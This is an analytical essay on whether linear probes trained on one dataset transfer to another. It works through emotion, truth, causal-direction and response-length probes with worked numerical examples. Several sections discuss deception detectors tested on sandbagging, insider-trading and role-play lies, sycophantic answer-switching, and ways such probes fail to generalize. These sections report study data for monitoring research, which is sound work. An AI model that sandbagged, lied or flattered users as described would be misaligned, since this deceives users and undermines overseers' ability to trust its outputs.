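Other studies have used similar reasoning about partial codes. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck describe a 2009 study by Eger and colleagues in which a classifier trained on written digits could distinguish numbers of dots, but not the reverse. Eger and colleagues took this as support for a theory that only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots also come to respond to digits. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* derives an asymmetric prediction from a theory in which conscious perception adds further processing to what happens unconsciously. On that theory, a classifier trained on unseen stimuli should work on seen ones, but one trained on seen stimuli may rely on activity that is missing when they go unseen. The same study found that seen stimuli were easier to decode, and this difference in signal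 would also favour transfer from unseen to seen.

Containment does produce an asymmetry. Suppose that two coordinates separate the classes in A, and only the first of them does so in B:

δ_A = (2, 2, 0), δ_B = (2, 0, 0).

A's probe gives weight to the second coordinate, which contributes only noise in B. Transfer from A to B gives *s* = 4/√8 = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. From B to A, *s* = 4/2 = 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. Transfer is better from the dataset with fewer signals to the one with more, as Etzel and colleagues expected.

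But we can't infer from the asymmetry which dataset's signals include the other's. Suppose δ_A stays at (2, 2, 0) and B's class difference becomes (1, 1, 1.41). Now B contains both of A's signals in weaker form, plus one that A lacks, so the containment is reversed. The lengths of the class differences and the angle between them are unchanged, so all four scores are too, including 0.84 from A to B and 0.92 from B to A. In both versions, each probe achieves 71 per cent of the signal-to-noise ratio of the target dataset's own probe. The AUROCs differ because A has the longer class difference.

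Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated containment by making the informative voxels in one dataset a small subset of those in the other. Transfer was better from the smaller set to the larger, even with equal noise. They suggest that researchers can infer containment from an asymmetry after showing that the noise levels are similar, but this inference fails in the example above, where the noise is equal. In their simulation, too, the dataset with fewer informative voxels had less total signal. Researchers would therefore need to match the own-dataset separation as well as the noise. With difference-of-means probes and equal noise in every direction, however, matching the separation would remove the asymmetry.

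*Multivariate cross-classification* describes another case, in which a classifier trained on imagined actions recognized performed ones, but one trained on performed actions did not recognize imagined ones. The paper calls such asymmetries an unresolved methodological issue. Unequal signal strength is an obvious possible explanation here too, if imagined actions produce weaker activity.

### Are emotions purer without emotion words?

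Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, bases a claim about language models' representations on an asymmetry of this kind. Keeman trained probes to recognize eight emotions in two sets of texts. One contains 80 crowdsourced descriptions with words such as "devastated" or "furious". The other contains 96 short scenes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words. In one scene, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a small urn stands beside a photograph.

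In all six models tested, probes transferred better from the keyword-free scenes to the keyword-rich descriptions than the reverse. Keeman interprets this as a sign that the keyword-free texts give a "purer, more generalizable emotion signal" and that probes trained on the keyword-rich texts rely partly on keywords.

The table compares the transfer scores with the own-dataset scores. Its percentages, which are not Keeman's, come from converting the AUROCs to signal-to-noise ratios and dividing each transfer ratio by the target dataset's own ratio. They are only a rough guide, because the scores summarize eight classes and several are close to the maximum of 1. Where an own-dataset score is 1.000, the calculation uses 0.9995, the lowest value that rounds to it, so those percentages are upper limits.

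| Model | Keywords, own | Keyword-free, own | Keywords → keyword-free | Keyword-free → keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 (58%) | 0.924 (46%) |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 (62%) | 0.961 (≤54%) |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 (69%) | 0.950 (≤50%) |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 (64%) | 0.947 (≤49%) |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 (63%) | 0.956 (≤52%) |
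| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 (69%) | 0.958 (≤53%) |

The keyword-rich set is the easier target in every model, so the own-dataset scores alone predict the direction of all six asymmetries. They can also account for the size of the gap. If the probes in the first row keep about 52 per cent of the target's signal-to-noise ratio in both directions, the predicted scores are 0.78 and 0.95, a wider gap than the actual 0.81 and 0.92.

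Relative to what is achievable on each target dataset, the keyword-trained probes do better. That doesn't show that their signal is purer either, because a probe trained on clearer examples may just have a better-estimated direction, as in the example with limited data. All six models were given the same two sets of texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent experiments would be.

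Keeman also reports that the gap shrinks with model size, from about 11 points in the 1B models to between 1.5 and 3.5 in the larger ones, and infers that larger models' representations of emotion depend less on the type of text. Some of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because the larger models' own scores on the keyword-free set are closer to 1. But the share of the score kept in transfer to that set also rises, from 58–62 per cent to 63–69 per cent, which modestly supports the inference.

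None of this undermines Keeman's finding that probes can recognize emotions without emotion words. Probes trained on the keyword-free scenes score at least 0.92 on the other set, so they learned something that works there. The scenes also cover three topics for each emotion, which should make topic a less useful cue. The probes could therefore have learned a purer signal, but the asymmetry is not evidence that they did.

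### Beating the target's own baseline

*How Much is Left?*, which studies probes that predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer, compares each transfer result with a baseline that always guesses the target dataset's median. This precaution, which the emotion study lacks, keeps a target with widely varying lengths from automatically making a probe look bad. The datasets include natural-language tasks, such as mathematics and trivia questions, and two synthetic tasks, counting up to a given number and counting down from one.

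Across three models, probes trained on natural language beat the target's baseline in 29 of 44 transfers. Probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28, both times from counting up to counting down. For transfers between the two kinds of data, the natural-language probes succeeded in 10 of 18 cases and the counting probes in none of 22. The paper reports a very small *p*-value for the overall difference but notes that the cells in a row are not independent. All 72 results come from 15 combinations of model and training set. The count also gives every success the same weight, including one in which the probe beat the baseline by 0.27 tokens.

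Weak signals in the natural-language targets can't fully explain the failures, because for each of those datasets, a probe trained on that dataset beats the baseline. According to the paper, a probe trained on counting can use any direction that happens to correlate with the number in the prompt. A probe trained on natural language needs a direction that works across many kinds of prompt, which should also work for counting.

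But the score in this study is the average error in tokens, which depends on the size of a probe's predictions as well as its direction. Suppose both kinds of data encode length along the same direction, exactly in counting and with noise in natural language. Fitting a probe to the noisy data shrinks its predictions toward the average. If its error on that data is 80 per cent of the baseline's, a typical figure in this study, its predictions move only 0.36 tokens for each token of change along the direction. On counting data with the same mean and spread, its predictions are too close to the average but still useful, with an error of 64 per cent of the baseline's. A probe fitted to counting has no such shrinkage, so on natural language its predictions include all the noise, and its error is 133 per cent of the baseline's. Only the transfer from natural language to counting succeeds, even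 though both probes found the same direction.

This can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's own probe has an error of 55 per cent of the baseline's. The same calculation predicts 66 per cent for a probe trained on counting, but the actual errors are 144 per cent for counting up and 125 per cent for counting down. Either these probes are also wrong by a constant amount, or they use a different direction. Refitting the offset and scale of each probe's predictions on the target, without changing its direction, would help show which is true.

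We can guess that Llama's probe trained on counting down learned to read the current number. When a model counts down, the number it has just written almost determines how many tokens remain, so a probe that read only that number would do very well. The same probe would tend to rank positions in the wrong order on counting up, where larger numbers tend to come closer to the end. At two tokens per number, its average error on counting up would be about 200 tokens, compared with 118 for the baseline. The error of Llama's counting-down probe there is 184 tokens, much closer to 200 than to the 35 tokens of the probe trained on counting up.

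### What symmetry can't rule out

Symmetric transfer is weak evidence that a probe has found the right concept, just as asymmetric transfer is weak evidence for two different codes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on questions that agree with common sense, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and tested it on questions whose premises contradict common sense. It then swapped the two sets. The accuracies were 0.969 and 0.975. The paper argues that this symmetry rules out a surface marker specific to the vocabulary of the commonsense questions.

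A marker found in only one of the sets would indeed struggle to explain these results, but that is because both scores are high, not because they are similar. A marker found in both sets would transfer just as symmetrically. Suppose that the second coordinate responds to some feature of the question's format, and that the format goes with the label in both sets:

δ_A = δ_B = (0, 3, 0).

If the first coordinate carries causal direction, neither probe uses it, yet with noise of variance 1, transfer is 0.98 in both directions. Transfer is also symmetric, at 0.84, between datasets with class differences (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), although each dataset has its own marker. Even two probes with nothing in common would transfer symmetrically, scoring 0.5 in both directions.

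A shared marker is a real possibility here, because both sets of questions come from the same benchmark and its templates. The paper acknowledges that its original label for causal direction is partly confounded with question format, and it treats separate tests designed to control for this as the better evidence.

The paper also reports a transfer matrix for 80 questions that contradict common sense, each phrased in five ways. Probes scored at least 0.96 on held-out questions in the phrasing they were trained on. Between phrasings, accuracy averaged 0.672 and was often very asymmetric. A probe trained on the original phrasing scored 0.838 on passive sentences, while one trained on passive sentences scored 0.500 on the original. Unequal signals are unlikely to explain this asymmetry, because the two probes had similar scores on their own phrasings, 0.963 and 0.981. The phrasing matrix comes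 from layer 16 and the symmetry test from layer 24, so the symmetry at one layer may not hold at the other.

Shifted thresholds could explain much of this asymmetry, because the scores are accuracies. A shift can affect only one direction of transfer. Take (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) again, and suppose that B's phrasing raises the second coordinate by 3 for every text, whatever its label. A's probe gives weight to that coordinate, so its scores on B all rise and it labels nearly everything positive. B's probe gives that coordinate no weight, so it is unaffected. The accuracies are 0.54 from A to B and 0.76 from B to A, although the AUROC is 0.84 both ways.

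Four of the twenty transfer scores between phrasings are exactly 0.500. The two labels are equally common, so a probe that gives every question the same answer would also score 0.500. AUROCs for the same cells would show whether those probes had lost the causal direction or only needed a different threshold.

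## What failed transfer shows

A shifted threshold can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy but doesn't affect its AUROC, so a low AUROC seems to be better evidence than low accuracy that two probes found different concepts. Some researchers have concluded from low AUROCs that language models have many local representations of truth and no general one. Others accept the scores but disagree with that conclusion.

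### The case for many truth directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct questions from seven datasets, had a language model grade the answers, and recorded the activation at the token that ends each answer. Three of the datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) mainly test recall of facts. The other four cover reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and harder mathematical word problems.

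Probes transferred well among the three recall datasets, but AUROC dropped considerably for most other pairs, and the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer. The cosine between probe directions was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs, and pairs with lower cosines tended to transfer worse. Results were similar for two other models.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. These scored about as well on their own datasets, but most pairs of probes for different datasets shared less than 15 per cent of their dimensions. This is weaker evidence that the probes found different concepts than it seems, because two sparse probes can read the same signal from different dimensions. If two dimensions carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep whichever is slightly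 more useful in the training sample and drop the other.

When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets together and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more flexible system, which routed each activation to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better. They concluded that models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable".

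Deception probes can transfer even worse. A 2026 test ran five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on honest and deceptive responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released with their probes. Llama 3.3 70B had written the responses in three settings: role-play, insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on their own datasets, depending on the model, but the 30 transfer scores averaged 0.468.

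In all five models included in that average, probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses largely in reverse, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The other 25 transfer scores averaged 0.52. It is also doubtful that all the probes were detecting deception. The small models were reading lies written by another model, and even in the smallest of them a probe trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on that dataset. Some feature of the multiple-choice format may have revealed the label. If so, the failed transfer shows that the probes learned different shortcuts, and is weak evidence about how a model represents deception.

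### One probe trained on everything

Ying and colleagues replied to the case for many directions with a larger matrix. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- *Definitional*, such as "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles".
- *Empirical*, such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes".
- *Logical*, such as "99 < 100".
- *Fictional*, such as "Peter Pan can fly".
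- *Ethical*, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

They added two datasets about lying. For the sycophancy dataset, they asked a model a science or mathematics question to find out what it believed, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, its response counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both cases.

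In the expectation-inverted dataset, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. The probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. In the other direction, the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe for good transfer among the five kinds of truth, which may have somewhat increased the contrast.

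They then trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. So one direction works for every domain, including pairs for which transfer had failed.

### What a joint probe can and can't show

A probe can miss a shared direction if something specific to its dataset is easier to read. Suppose truth raises the first coordinate by 2 in two datasets. A second coordinate rises by 4 with truth in dataset A and falls by 4 with truth in dataset B:

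δ_A = (2, 4), δ_B = (2, −4).

With noise of variance 1, a difference-of-means probe trained on A relies mostly on the second coordinate and ranks B almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both datasets averages the two class differences, so the second coordinate cancels out. The resulting direction, (1, 0), scores 0.92 on each dataset. Training on either dataset alone doesn't produce this direction, because using the second coordinate improves the score on that dataset.

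However, a joint probe can also succeed when the datasets have nothing in common. Suppose that two unrelated variables separate the classes:

δ_A = (4, 0), δ_B = (0, 4).

The joint probe adds them up and gets the direction (1, 1). It scores even better than in the previous case:

| Class differences | Own-dataset AUROC | Transfer AUROC | Joint probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) and (2, −4) | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
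| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

These may not be two different kinds of case. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the class differences in the second row become (2.83, 2.83) and (2.83, −2.83), which look like one shared coordinate and one that reverses. We would need a reason to think the model uses the shared axis, and not the original two, before calling that coordinate a general representation of truth.

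A joint probe that adds up unrelated variables also picks up the noise of each one, so its score falls as variables are added. With three unrelated signals of strength 4, it scores 0.95 on each dataset, and with seven it scores 0.86. Five of Ying and colleagues' seven domains already transferred to one another, so a joint probe may have had to combine only about three signals. Their joint result is therefore good evidence of a shared readout but weak evidence of a single concept. They themselves suggest that a general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones.

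The joint probe can't be tracking literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher when the user asks for a fact and lower when the user asks for a dishonest person's statements. A probe that tracks whether the model does what the user expects would pass both tests, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many lie detectors track obedience. But such a probe would fail on sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples. The joint direction therefore probably combines at least two properties.

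The low scores on the expectation-inverted dataset are ambiguous for a related reason. A probe for literal truth would score close to 0 there, and a probe for obedience close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements score about 0.55, perhaps because they respond to neither property in this setting, or because they respond about equally to both and the responses cancel out. A transfer score near chance therefore doesn't necessarily mean the probe found nothing relevant in the target dataset.

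### Datasets left out of training

A joint probe provides better evidence when it is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. If the probe has only combined unrelated signals, it should score about 0.5 on a new dataset, however many datasets it was trained on. If all the datasets share a signal, its score should rise with the number of training datasets, because the signals specific to each one average out.

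Suppose each class difference has a shared coordinate of 2 and a private coordinate of 4. A probe trained on one dataset then scores 0.74 on another. Training on six datasets raises this to 0.86, and training on forty raises it to 0.91, close to the 0.92 that a probe using only the shared coordinate would score. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset would score 0.999.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was right 82 per cent of the time on that dataset and 54 per cent of the time on eight others, where chance was 50. When they trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, accuracy on the same eight, which came from three other kinds, rose to about 70 per cent. Adding datasets generally helped, but 10 examples from each worked nearly as well as 800. We would expect this if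 signals private to each dataset were the problem, since more examples from the same dataset don't average out its private signal.

Shared artifacts may explain some of the improvement. GPT models wrote the false answers for most of the text-generation datasets, including TriviaQA, which was one of the eight test sets. A probe could transfer to some extent by recognizing how GPT writes falsehoods.

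*The Confidence Manifold* reports larger gains. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, all instruction-tuned. The same procedure added at most five points in three older GPT-2 models. But the comparison changes the type of training data as well as the number of datasets. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to invite misconceptions, and the probes trained on three datasets also learned from more ordinary questions. A probe trained on one ordinary question set might have transferred well too.

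Both results seem to conflict with the failure of mixtures in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the probes had different tasks. Liu and colleagues and *The Confidence Manifold* used answers supplied by the researchers, and the model could often identify the false ones. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. A model that writes a wrong answer often has no better one available, so the probe may have to rely on signs of uncertainty. These signs could easily differ between failing to recall a name and making an arithmetic error.

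Azizian and colleagues' results also fit a shared signal better than their conclusion suggests. When they trained a joint probe on all seven datasets, it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, much as in Ying and colleagues' experiment. In the example with a shared coordinate of 2 and private coordinates of 4, a joint probe scores 0.96 on each of seven datasets when trained on all of them, but 0.86 on a dataset left out of training. A shared signal is therefore compatible with a small loss when the target dataset is included in training and a larger loss when it isn't.

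Two other arguments in the paper have the same weakness. Azizian and colleagues combined the six other datasets' directions, weighted to best fit the seventh dataset's labels, and the result still fell short of the seventh dataset's own probe. This shows that the seventh direction has a component that the other six can't reproduce, but it may still overlap with them. They also found that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. They took this as confirmation that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because adding overlapping directions should cause interference. But adding parallel directions gives the same direction. With difference-of-means probes and datasets of equal size, the sum points in the same direction as the joint probe, however much the separate directions overlap.

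The size of the shared signal is still in dispute. There is fairly good evidence that a shared signal for supplied statements and answers carries over to new datasets. But the mixture result suggests that little of the signal for whether a model's own answers are correct carries over from factual recall to biology or mathematics.

### Scores below chance

Transfer AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.50 are both failures for a detector, but they are quite different as evidence, because reversing the sign of the scores turns 0.16 into 0.84 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. In the five small models that read deceptive responses, reversing the role-play probe's scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging. The probe would still fail as a detector, because nobody could know to reverse the sign without labelled examples from the new dataset.

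A score well below chance is evidence that the two datasets have something in common. Two unrelated directions at right angles would normally give a score near 0.5. With difference-of-means probes, an AUROC below 0.5 means the class differences point more than 90 degrees apart. Something that separates the classes in one dataset also separates them in the other, but with the opposite labels.

Sometimes the labelling reverses a probe's direction, as with the expectation-inverted probe, which scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Its training labels treated true statements as lies, so a probe that learned literal truth from them would have its sign reversed. Measured against literal truth in both datasets, it scores about 0.72.

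Negation is the best-understood case of reversed transfer. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", may rank negated ones in reverse. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained this with a two-dimensional account, which it supported with results from several model families. Along one direction, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other direction, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. If truth shifts these two coordinates by *G* and *Q*, the class differences are

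δ_affirmative = (*G*, *Q*), δ_negated = (*G*, −*Q*).

Their dot product is *G*² − *Q*². With equal noise in all directions, transfer is above chance when *G* is larger, at chance when the two are equal, and below chance when *Q* is larger, as with the earlier pair (2, 4) and (2, −4). Transfer between affirmative and negated statements can therefore fall below chance even when a general truth direction works for both.

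Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) that the balance between the two coordinates changes from layer to layer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on its own dataset from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, this reversal had disappeared and the probe transferred well.

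Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer that *Truth is Universal* analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the other. If we treat these shares as proportional to *Q*² and *G*², the cosine between the two class differences is about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12 and positive after that. The early probes may have responded to whether the city and the country belong together, which the model can compute before it accounts for "not".

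Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. A researcher who tested only layer 7 might have concluded that the model represents the truth of affirmative and negated statements in opposite ways, while testing only a middle layer might have suggested a single representation. Either conclusion would have been right for the layer tested but wrong for the model as a whole.

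The layer may also affect the reversed deception scores. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe trained on role-play scored 0.157 on sandbagging at a layer about 27 per cent of the way through the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got 0.606 with the same model and the same two collections at layer 15, nearly halfway through. They also prepared the data somewhat differently, so the layer may not explain the whole difference.

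### When the method causes the failure

Two datasets can have the same class difference and still produce logistic probes that transfer poorly. Suppose truth raises the first coordinate by 1 in both datasets and leaves the second unchanged, so the class difference is δ = (1, 0). The noise in each coordinate has variance 1, but the correlation between the two coordinates' noise is +0.8 in dataset A and −0.8 in dataset B.

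In A, the second coordinate is useful even though it contains no information about truth. When the noise raises the first coordinate, it usually raises the second as well, so a probe can subtract part of the second to cancel some of the noise. Logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The variance of its scores in A is

1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36,

so *s* = 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUROC is 0.88. In B, the same subtraction adds noise. The variance is 1 + 0.64 + 1.28 = 2.92, which gives *s* = 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.66. A difference-of-means probe ignores the second coordinate and scores 0.76 in every cell.

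| Type of probe | Own-dataset AUROC | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The logistic matrix looks like partial evidence for two truth directions, while the other matrix looks like perfect transfer. Both describe the same activations.

If datasets A and B have the same class difference δ, correcting for A's noise can pull the transfer score towards chance but not below it. A's probe separates the class means in B by δᵀΣ_A⁻¹δ, which is positive for any noise covariance Σ_A. So if two well-estimated logistic probes give reversed rankings, the class differences in their datasets must differ.

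Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the two types of probe. When the training data included the test datasets, logistic regression averaged 79 per cent accuracy and the difference of means 72 per cent. On unseen kinds of task, logistic regression fell to 69 per cent and the difference of means to 70. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the difference of means scored 77 per cent on unseen tasks and logistic regression 72. Part of the failed transfer in a matrix of logistic probes may therefore occur because the probes fit noise in their training tasks, rather than because the model represents truth differently in each task.

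The prompt can also change the result. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements presented alone and on the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probe directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. If this meant the probes had found different concepts, then asking a model about a statement would give it a new concept of truth.

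Asking for an assessment also improved some of the transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to factual statements without a question, but averaged 0.96 when the prompt asked for an assessment. Probes trained on one-operation sums already averaged 0.96 without a question and rose to about 1.00 with one. Mathematics was one of the isolated clusters in the work of Azizian and colleagues, but here a probe trained on simple arithmetic can separate true statements about cities from false ones, at least when the statements are supplied.

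A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country also transferred poorly to lists of five cities. It scored only 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model judges the two-city statements by checking two facts instead of counting, so the two probes may depend on different computations even though both datasets test whether a count is correct.

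Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, can also weaken transfer. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training pushed sycophancy away from other kinds of truth. In the Qwen models, they found the same separation between the probe directions only when they increased the penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect depends on how they fitted the probe as well as on post-training.

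### Searching for a part that transfers

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a failed probe contains a part that would have transferred. They represented the role-play activations by their 100 leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then selected components one at a time, always adding the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. They used only role-play data to set the probe's weights, but they used target labels to choose the components. They tested the resulting probe on target examples held out from this search.

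On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. Transfer to sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging itself within the 100 components. Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, and that the original probe failed because it gave weight to directions that do not generalize.

But a search like this could succeed even if the datasets had nothing in common. Suppose that each of 100 components differs between the classes by either +0.4 or −0.4, with noise of variance 1, and that the signs in the source are unrelated to the signs in the target. Each dataset's own probe scores 0.998, and transfer averages about 0.5. The signs agree by chance on around half of the components. If we use target labels to pick 14 of these, a probe trained on them in the source scores 0.86 on the target. Testing on held-out target examples would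 not expose the problem, because the signs of those 14 components are the same throughout the target dataset.

Yoo and Skapars' other experiment avoids this problem by selecting the components without target data. A language model described how the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component differed, then rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of two insider-trading datasets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This is better evidence that the original probe mixed a general signal with features of the role-play data, though it comes from one model and one source dataset.

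### Removing confounders from the labels

Another remedy is to change the labels so that surface features of an answer can't predict them. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They asked three small models TriviaQA questions and appended either "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was right, so "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one both counted as positive. They balanced the four combinations of correct or wrong answer and appended word. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, length alone no longer helps, because half of the short answers are followed by the wrong word.

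They compared these probes with ordinary ones, trained at the end of the answer to predict correctness directly. Both kinds were small neural networks, not linear probes. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of the ordinary probe, then that of the probe trained with the new labels.

| Model | TriviaQA (own dataset) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
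| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

In Gemma and Llama, the new labels lowered the own-dataset score and raised both transfer scores, as we would expect if the ordinary probes had relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen's results are harder to interpret. Its own-dataset score rose by almost 12 points, so the better transfer to HaluEval may simply reflect a stronger signal.

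The two kinds of probe differ in the tokens they read as well as in their labels. Appending "True" or "False" may prompt the model to assess the answer, much like the questions Poulis and colleagues added. Bhandari and colleagues say training ordinary probes at the appended word would separate the effect of the new labels from the effect of the token.

They also acknowledge that a neural network could get around the balancing by combining two cues. If short answers are usually correct, it could beat chance using only length and the appended word, by predicting "right" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and "wrong" otherwise. A linear probe can't combine two separate cues this way unless the model has already done so. Linear probes did transfer, though less well. Fisher's discriminant scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA.

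These results show that some failures of transfer come from the training labels, and that a probe for the correctness of a model's own answers can transfer to new questions. They don't contradict the clusters that Azizian and colleagues found, because all three datasets mainly test factual recall. A harder test would be to train a probe on TriviaQA with the new labels and check whether it also detects the model's arithmetic mistakes.

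## Comparing probes by the angle between their directions

If two probes found the same direction, the angle between their weight vectors should be small. Measuring that angle seems more direct than testing one probe on the other's data, and Azizian and colleagues used it alongside failed transfer to argue for separate truth directions. Call the two probe directions *u* and *v*. The usual measure is the Euclidean cosine,

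cos(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It depends only on the weights and ignores how much the activations vary along each dimension, so it can be badly wrong about whether two probes behave alike.

### How the cosine can mislead

Two probes can transfer extremely well even if the cosine between their directions is small. Suppose a dataset's class difference is δ = (3, 0, 0) and the noise has standard deviations of 1, 0.05 and 0.05. Probes with the directions *u* = (1, 3, 0) and *v* = (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.10, which puts them 84 degrees apart, but both score 0.98 on this dataset. Each probe puts most of its weight on a dimension that hardly varies, so that weight has almost no effect on the ranking.

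Probes can easily end up with such weights. The Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ divides the difference between class means in each dimension by the noise variance in that dimension, so a tiny difference gets a large weight where the noise is small. If the class means in one training set also differed by 0.0225 in the second dimension, about what chance would produce with ten examples per class, the Fisher direction would be (1, 3, 0). The same chance difference in the third dimension of another training set would give (1, 0, 3).

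Probes can also transfer poorly when the cosine between their directions is large. Let δ = (1, 0), with noise variances of 0.01 and 100, and let the directions be *u* = (1, 0.3) and *v* = (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.96. Probe *v* sorts the dataset almost perfectly, but probe *u* scores 0.59 because its small second weight multiplies a very noisy dimension.

Activations in language models vary far more along some directions than others, so both errors are plausible in practice. They may help explain why the cosines Azizian and colleagues measured correlated with transfer at only 0.59.

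### Weights are not class differences

Neuroscientists had a related problem when they used classifier weights to map brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier may give a large weight to a channel, such as an electrode, that contains no information about the classes. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

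In their second example, the class difference is (3, 0), yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), again because the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers the class difference. The covariance of the noise gives the same direction with simpler numbers. The two noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance between the channels is −0.30, so the result is

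(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this distinction to language models. A class difference is a displacement in activation space, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score. If a linear map converts model A's activations into model B's, the same map converts a class difference, but converting the probe's weights requires the transpose of the map from B to A.

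A cosine between logistic probes is therefore not comparable to a cosine between difference-of-means probes. In the first example above, the two Fisher directions have a cosine of 0.10, but the differences in class means used to compute them, (3, 0.0225, 0) and (3, 0, 0.0225), have a cosine above 0.999.

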